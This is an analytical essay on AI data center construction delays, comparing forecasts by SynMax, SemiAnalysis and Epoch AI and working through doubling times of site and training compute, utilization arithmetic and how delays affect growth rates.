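Four of the ten projects (40%) are late. They are mostly small, so only 350 of the 2,150 promised megawatts (16%) are late. The analyst had already left three of them out of the forecast, so it drops by only 50 MW, or just under 3%.

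If one of the newcomers had promised 1,500 MW instead of 100, the share of late projects would still be 40%, but the share of late megawatts would rise to 49%. The forecast would still fall by only 50 MW, because the analyst never believed the 1,500 MW promise. A single speculative announcement can therefore produce a headline that half of all planned capacity is late.

Projects that open early also keep a total stable, but the example leaves them out. At one campus, SynMax expected one unit to open six months after its promised date and another to open more than seven months before its own.

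SynMax's 40% and SemiAnalysis's 1% can therefore both be accurate. The example doesn't explain the gap between 14–16 GW and 21 GW, however. Both are forecasts of how much capacity will actually open in the same country in the same year, so at least one is wrong unless their units differ.

### Why projects are late

SynMax finds that projects usually keep to schedule once they are under construction, and most of the delay comes before land clearing. Permits, local opposition and the wait for power all occur in that period. A lack of power can also delay a finished building. High-power transformers typically took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Sightline figures in the second Tom's Hardware article. Electrical equipment is less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one missing part can stop the whole project. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues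 describe utilities that promise power for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers or breakers.

Construction executives on OpenAI projects also told the Financial Times that they didn't have enough electricians and other specialists. According to Delfineo's summary of the article, remote sites can raise labor costs by up to 30%. The shortage fits poorly with SynMax's view that construction is not the problem, though it could delay the start of some projects without slowing those already under way.

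The sources disagree most about local opposition. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper. For example, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there.

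They accept that opposition can badly delay a well-funded project, and their main example is Stargate's 2.2 GW campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The plan was to run two gas plants there, each emitting just less than the level that would require a stricter permit. State officials doubted that the plants would stay below that level, received about 7,155 comments, and postponed their decision. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these needed a new gas pipeline, and the state had already refused to let it cross state land. Federal regulators then began a full review of the route.

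SemiAnalysis now expects first power at the site in 2029, but Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI had seen foundation work there in February, so a site can be contracted and under construction without a settled source of power.

Other projects are late because inexperienced developers promised too much. At a site in New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 100 MW to the cloud company Nebius by the end of 2025, but in mid-December only about 25 MW had power. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned four. That is still very fast by industry standards, so a high rate of delay does not mean that build times are getting longer.

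### What has opened in 2026

There seems to be no complete public count of the capacity added in 2026 as of early December. The closest recent figure is from the real estate firm CBRE, where Vincent (2026) reports that the main US leasing markets had 10.9 GW in the first half of the year, with 1.4% of it vacant. The 10.9 GW is the total stock, including capacity opened in earlier years.

Data on individual sites shows only a small part of how much planned capacity is late. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene and Colossus 2 together added about 1.6 GW of IT power between the start of the year and the end of November.

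New capacity can set a record even in a year when many projects are late. If half of Sightline's 16 GW slipped, the remaining 8 GW would still be a third more than the nearly 6 GW it counted in 2025. Wang told Axios in February that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the reports of delays and cancellations as real but "not the whole story".

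Even a full count for 2026 may not show whether SynMax or SemiAnalysis was closer, because trackers disagree about 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity that year, Jefferies 8.9 GW according to BTW Media, and SynMax about 11 GW. The highest count exceeds the lowest by about 5 GW, as much as the gap between 21 GW and the top of SynMax's range for 2026. Some of the difference comes from scope, since Sightline leaves out sites below 50 MW and projects announced before 2024.

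## From construction pace to the growth of training compute

Forecasters use the opening dates of individual sites to calculate growth rates. Epoch AI alone publishes at least four such rates, with doubling times from about five months to ten, and they are easy to confuse. Its page *AI data centers* has two nearly identical headlines from 2026, one for the record *computing* capacity at a single site, which has doubled every 7 months, and one for the record *power* capacity, which has doubled every 10.

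The table lists the four rates. A doubling time of d months equals a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d), so doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3× a year.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | Since August 2024 | Record-holding sites in Epoch AI's database |
| IT power of the largest single site | 2.3× | 10 months | Since mid-2024 | The same database |
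| Compute of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 | Estimates of chip sales, mostly from revenue |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 | Estimates for individual models |

The two site records fit together once better chips are taken into account. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year:

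2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2

This is very close to the 3.3× for compute. The choice of unit matters more over time. A forecast that applied the growth rate of power to compute would be too low by a factor of two after two years.

### Why global capacity went from 7 months to 9

In January 2026, Epoch AI's headline figure was that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In late October, it published a new headline figure of nine months. Most of the change comes from where Epoch AI starts the trend line, rather than from a slowdown during 2026.

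For the January figure, Epoch AI fitted one exponential line to quarterly chip sales from 2022 onward, which gave 3.3× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. For the October figure, Epoch AI separated the surge of 2023, when sales grew roughly 6×, from the period since 2024, when they have grown about 2.5× a year. Averaging one year of the surge with two years at the newer rate gives almost exactly the old result:

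(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The estimates behind the January headline already included the surge. They add up to about 91,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9× increase. The true increase was slightly smaller, because the Google figures for 2022 start only at the end of October. Growth in sales therefore slowed around the beginning of 2024, two years before the seven-month headline appeared.

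Sales growth may have slowed again since then, but Epoch AI's evidence for this isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from one quarter to the next, reaching 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

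Both headlines also use "capacity" for something that is really a rate of sales. The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7× the amount added in 2024. Suppose the stock was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and 3 units a year later, so 2025 added 2 units. If additions then grow 2.5× in 2026, they come to 5 units, and the stock rises from 3 to 8:

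8 / 3 ≈ 2.7

Growth of the stock would fall from 3× to 2.7× even though sales stayed exactly on trend, which could easily lead to another headline about a slowdown.

An older Epoch AI figure, 2.3× a year, measures growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and includes several years before the boom, so it is not comparable with either headline figure.

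### The supercomputer study of April 2025

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), also arrived at nine months, but for individual machines. It used data on about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. It defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

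The growth estimate covers only the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first became operational. Performance across these systems grew 2.5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4× to 2.7×. About half of the growth came from using more chips and half from faster chips, each contributing 1.6× a year.

The interval is narrow, but it doesn't account for systems the researchers never found. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Google's TPUs are especially underrepresented because the company publishes little about where it installs them.

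This study and the October headline both give nine months, but the match is mostly a coincidence. The study measures the top ten machines over six years, while the headline measures worldwide sales over less than three years.

The size of the largest site has since grown faster than the study's trend. In early 2025 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips. Colossus 2 now has nearly 1.5 million H100e. Growth of 2.5× a year from Colossus 1 would have led to about 1 million by late November 2026, and the study's higher rate for company-owned systems, 2.7×, would have led to 1.2 million.

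### Nine records and a trend line

The seven-month doubling time for the largest site comes from very few data points. Epoch AI fitted a line to the dates on which the compute of the largest site reached a new high. It reports ten past observations, though its published table lists nine.

| Date | Record holder | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 11, 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| Sep 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
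| Feb 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Oct 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| Dec 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| Mar 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

A line through these nine points also gives 3.3× a year, so a missing tenth point makes little difference. The dates are a bigger problem because nearly all of them are inferred. The June 2025 date for New Carlisle, for example, comes from finished roofs and the 150-day rule. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the record dates to be within three months of the true date, and 80% of the capacities to be within a factor of 1.3.

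Epoch AI tested how much these errors matter by running 1,000 simulations, randomly changing the dates and capacities and refitting the line each time. The middle 90% of the growth rates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, which means doubling times from about ten months down to five. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. The range is wide enough that the largest site may have grown no faster than chip sales.

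A site can also appear to hold a record only because its capacity was overestimated. Prometheus holds two of the nine records, and it turned out that one of its tents should not have been counted. If the series still included that tent, at least one of those records is too high.

A simple check is to compare the first well-known record with the current one. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e on September 2, 2024, and Epoch AI's revised estimate for Colossus 2 on November 27, 2026, was 1,475,000, or 14.75 times as much after 2.23 years:

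14.75^(1/2.23) ≈ 3.3

This matches the trend only because of the revision. With the previous estimate of 1,112,000 H100e, the same calculation gives 2.9×. The record may also have reached its current level some time before the revision.

The projected sites imply slower growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight site to take the record in October 2027 with 2 million H100e, followed by QTS Cedar Rapids in November with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion on January 1, 2028, with 3.7 million. The table shows growth over three periods.

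| Period | Increase in the record | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 to Nov 2026 | 14.75× | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Nov 2026 to Jan 2028 (projected) | 2.5× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Sep 2024 to Jan 2028 (projected) | 37× | 3.0× | 8 months |

Epoch AI describes late 2027 and early 2028 as a return to the trend. This is generous, because the trend line reaches 5.2 million H100e on January 1, 2028, and Hyperion would be 29% below it, just above the lower bound of the 90% prediction interval.

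Before then, the record could fall much further behind the trend line. Colossus 2 is due to grow to about 1.5 GW of IT power, or roughly 1.8 million H100e at its current ratio of compute to power. The trend line reaches 3.9 million H100e on September 30, 2027, the day before Goodnight is due to take the record. An analyst measuring growth that day would find a sharp slowdown, most of which would be gone three months later.

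### How much training a site can do

A site's compute is a rate, like the speed of a car. The training compute of a model is a total number of operations, or FLOP, and it also depends on how long the run lasts and how busy the chips are:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that a run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some fail during a long run.

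Consider a site with 1 million H100e that runs a single training job for 100 days at 40% utilization. At 8-bit precision, each H100e can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds:

10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The next table changes one input at a time, then changes several together.

| Run on 1 million H100e, unless noted | Training compute |
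|---|---|
| 100 days, 40% utilization, 8-bit | 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Only half of the chips | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 30% utilization | 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 16-bit precision | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | 12.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 60 days, 30% utilization, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days, 50% utilization, 8-bit | 15.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The last two rows describe the same site but differ by a factor of ten, which is as much as two years of growth in the largest site.

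Chips perform fewer operations per second on longer numbers, so a site's computing speed depends on the number format. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus 1, which has 200,000 chips, at 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is 10¹⁵ per chip, half the 8-bit rate. H100e reflects only peak speed, so two sites with the same H100e total can differ in utilization.

The formula can also be used in reverse as a check on published estimates. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that tabulates Epoch AI's data on models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run on record, at 10²⁶·⁷ or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI trained it on roughly 100,000 H100e:

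5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

The training run would have taken 147 days at 16-bit precision. Both are reasonable lengths for a training run, so the estimate is plausible, but the calculation can't show which format xAI used.

### Why training runs have grown faster than sites

Training compute has grown 5× a year, while the largest site has grown 3.3× a year. Something other than larger sites must account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 a year. However, the two rates cover different periods. The supercomputer study's 2.5× is a better comparison for the years before 2025, and it leaves a gap of 2× a year.

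One likely reason for the gap is that developers started with training runs that were small compared with the largest machines. The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. For several years, developers could make their runs larger by using more of the computing capacity that was technically possible at one site, but they can't do this once a run fills the largest site.

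Longer training runs can fill the gap for a while. If run length alone supplied the missing 1.5× a year, a 100-day run would become a 230-day run after two years and a 530-day run after four. By then, a developer might do better to wait for faster chips and start later. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the rate of computation, but only once, which covers the gap for about 20 months.

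In late 2025, Epoch AI projected a training run on 2.5 million H100e within two years, assuming that all growth in training compute comes from more chips. If longer runs and other improvements continued to contribute 1.5× a year, the same run would need only about 1.1 million H100e, which Colossus 2 already has. To use 2.5 million, a developer would have to wait for Cedar Rapids or combine several sites.

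Training a model across several sites would remove the limit set by the size of the largest site. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon, though developers have demonstrated it on runs smaller than the largest ones. The gain could be large, since OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost four times as much as the world's largest site had at the time.

A developer's total compute may therefore be a better guide to its future training runs than the compute at the largest site. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its compute grew roughly 4× a year, according to Epoch AI, which notes that the compute used in training runs has grown at a similar rate.

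OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's total because it started as a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated that if the two companies had 20% and grew 4× a year while the world's total grew 3×, their share would pass 80% within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI has since found for chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the supply of chips.

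Epoch AI estimates that keeping up 4× growth at that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Epoch doubts this is feasible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The arithmetic is sound, but the starting shares are tentative, and the date depends on how quickly the two companies' growth slows by itself.

### The share of compute that goes to training

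Developers don't use all their chips for training. They also need them for inference, which means running finished models for users, and for experiments. Few companies publish how they divide their compute, but Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic allow a rough estimate for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that services run by cloud companies brought in 20–25% of the revenue from using Anthropic's models and took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. If compute was proportional to revenue, inference took:

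10% / 0.25 = 40% to 10% / 0.20 = 50%

That leaves 50–60% for research and training. This is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that most of Anthropic's compute spending went to those two uses, but it is not an independent check, because Epoch AI used that fact to get the 10%.

The largest training run gets less than this because research compute also goes to experiments, smaller models and failed runs. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would provide 635 million H100e-days in a year. The example run above, with 1 million H100e for 100 days, would use 100 million H100e-days, or 16% of that total. A company could double its largest run's share without buying more chips, or halve that share if user demand grew.

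Inference may need fewer chips than its growth suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Newer systems evidently run agents better than their H100e ratings imply. This could leave more compute for training, unless demand for agents grows even faster.

Spending is a poor proxy for compute. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the added spending reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

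Leasing also means that the company that owns a site may not be the one training models there. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so SpaceX can own the world's largest site and still not be able to use all of it for its own next model. A forecast of one developer's compute has to subtract the capacity the developer leases to rivals and add the capacity it rents from others.

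All this makes it hard to tell whether training compute is still growing 5× a year. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and the known figures don't rise steadily. *Power & grid demand* lists GPT-5 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, less than a sixth of the figure for the older GPT-4.5. Poleg finds in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest known run up to August 2026 drew just over 100 MW, less than a tenth of the IT power at Colossus 2 today.

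The largest runs of 2026 may be missing from the public data. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026. A site with 1 million H100e could complete that run in about 70 days at 40% utilization. The existing sites are therefore large enough for the trend to have continued, though it may not have.

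### What delays do to growth

Suppose every site opens four months late. If the schedule called for capacity to grow 3.3× a year, the capacity on any given date is what the schedule promised for four months earlier:

3.3^(−4/12) ≈ 0.67

Capacity stays a third below schedule but still grows 3.3× a year, because every site is late by the same amount. The table shows the shortfall for other delays and growth rates.

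| Every site late by | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| 4 months | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| 12 months | 60% | 70% | 80% |

A short delay therefore greatly reduces the compute running on a particular day but has much less effect on when a given amount becomes available. "A third less compute than planned" sounds much worse than "four months late", but both describe the same situation.

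Growth does slow in the year when the delays first appear. If sites have been on time and then all become four months late over the course of a year, capacity grows by only eight months' worth of the schedule:

3.3^(8/12) ≈ 2.2

The next year, it grows 3.3× again. Someone who looked only at the first year could mistake a one-time delay for a permanent slowdown.

Growth stays lower only if the delays keep getting longer. If the delay grows by two months each year, builders complete ten months of the schedule every twelve months, and growth falls from 3.3× to about 2.7× a year (3.3^(10/12)). The doubling time rises from seven months to a little over eight.

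Public data doesn't show clearly whether delays are getting longer. Sightline Climate expected a larger share to be delayed in 2026 than in 2025, but that share doesn't measure how long the delays are. SynMax found a shorter median build time in 2025, which suggests that delays may not be getting longer.

Epoch AI's forecasts suggest instead that delays are proportional to the time remaining. At the sites in its November 2025 forecast, the remaining work took at least about a third longer than expected. If the same happened at Hyperion, the date it reaches 3.7 million H100e would slip from January 1 to mid-May 2028. The record would then grow 1.9× a year from November 2026, instead of 2.3×. Five forecasts are a weak basis for a correction, and two of those sites have yet to reach a gigawatt, but assuming no delay would fit the results so far even less well.

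### What a two-year build time reveals in advance

New gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years from land clearing to their first gigawatt. At that pace, a field still uncleared in early December 2026 would reach a gigawatt in about January 2029, so most new sites that could hold the record before then should already be visible from above.

Epoch AI expects Hyperion, Cedar Rapids and Goodnight to be the next three sites to hold the record for largest site, and all three were visible well in advance. Their first entries in its data, which show no capacity running, date from December 2024, January 2025 and May 2025 respectively, 28 to 36 months before each is due to take the record. Epoch AI reviewed all the sites it knew of that could become the largest and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than the current trend through 2028.

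Such a list gives forecasters an upper limit for a training run at one site, in Hyperion's case more than a year before the site is due to open. With 3.7 million H100e, Hyperion could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization and 8-bit precision. If the site opened on time and the run started immediately, the run would end in April 2028. Extending the 5× trend from Grok 4 to that date gives 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much. To stay on the trend, Meta or another developer would have to train for longer, use several sites or get more computation out of each chip.

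Power is easier to predict this far ahead than compute. The building, substation and cooling limit how much power the chips can draw, but the owner can choose the chips much later. One gigawatt of IT power supports about 690,000 H100e with H100s or 1.2 million with GB200s. Chip sales help narrow the compute estimate, but they usually come only a few months before the chips start running.

Conversions and expansions can also appear on shorter notice. Colossus 2 went from first visible work to a running cluster in under eight months, and a site that already has buildings and power may need only new chips. A list of cleared fields would not have included Colossus 2 until early 2025, about 16 months before it became the largest site in the world.
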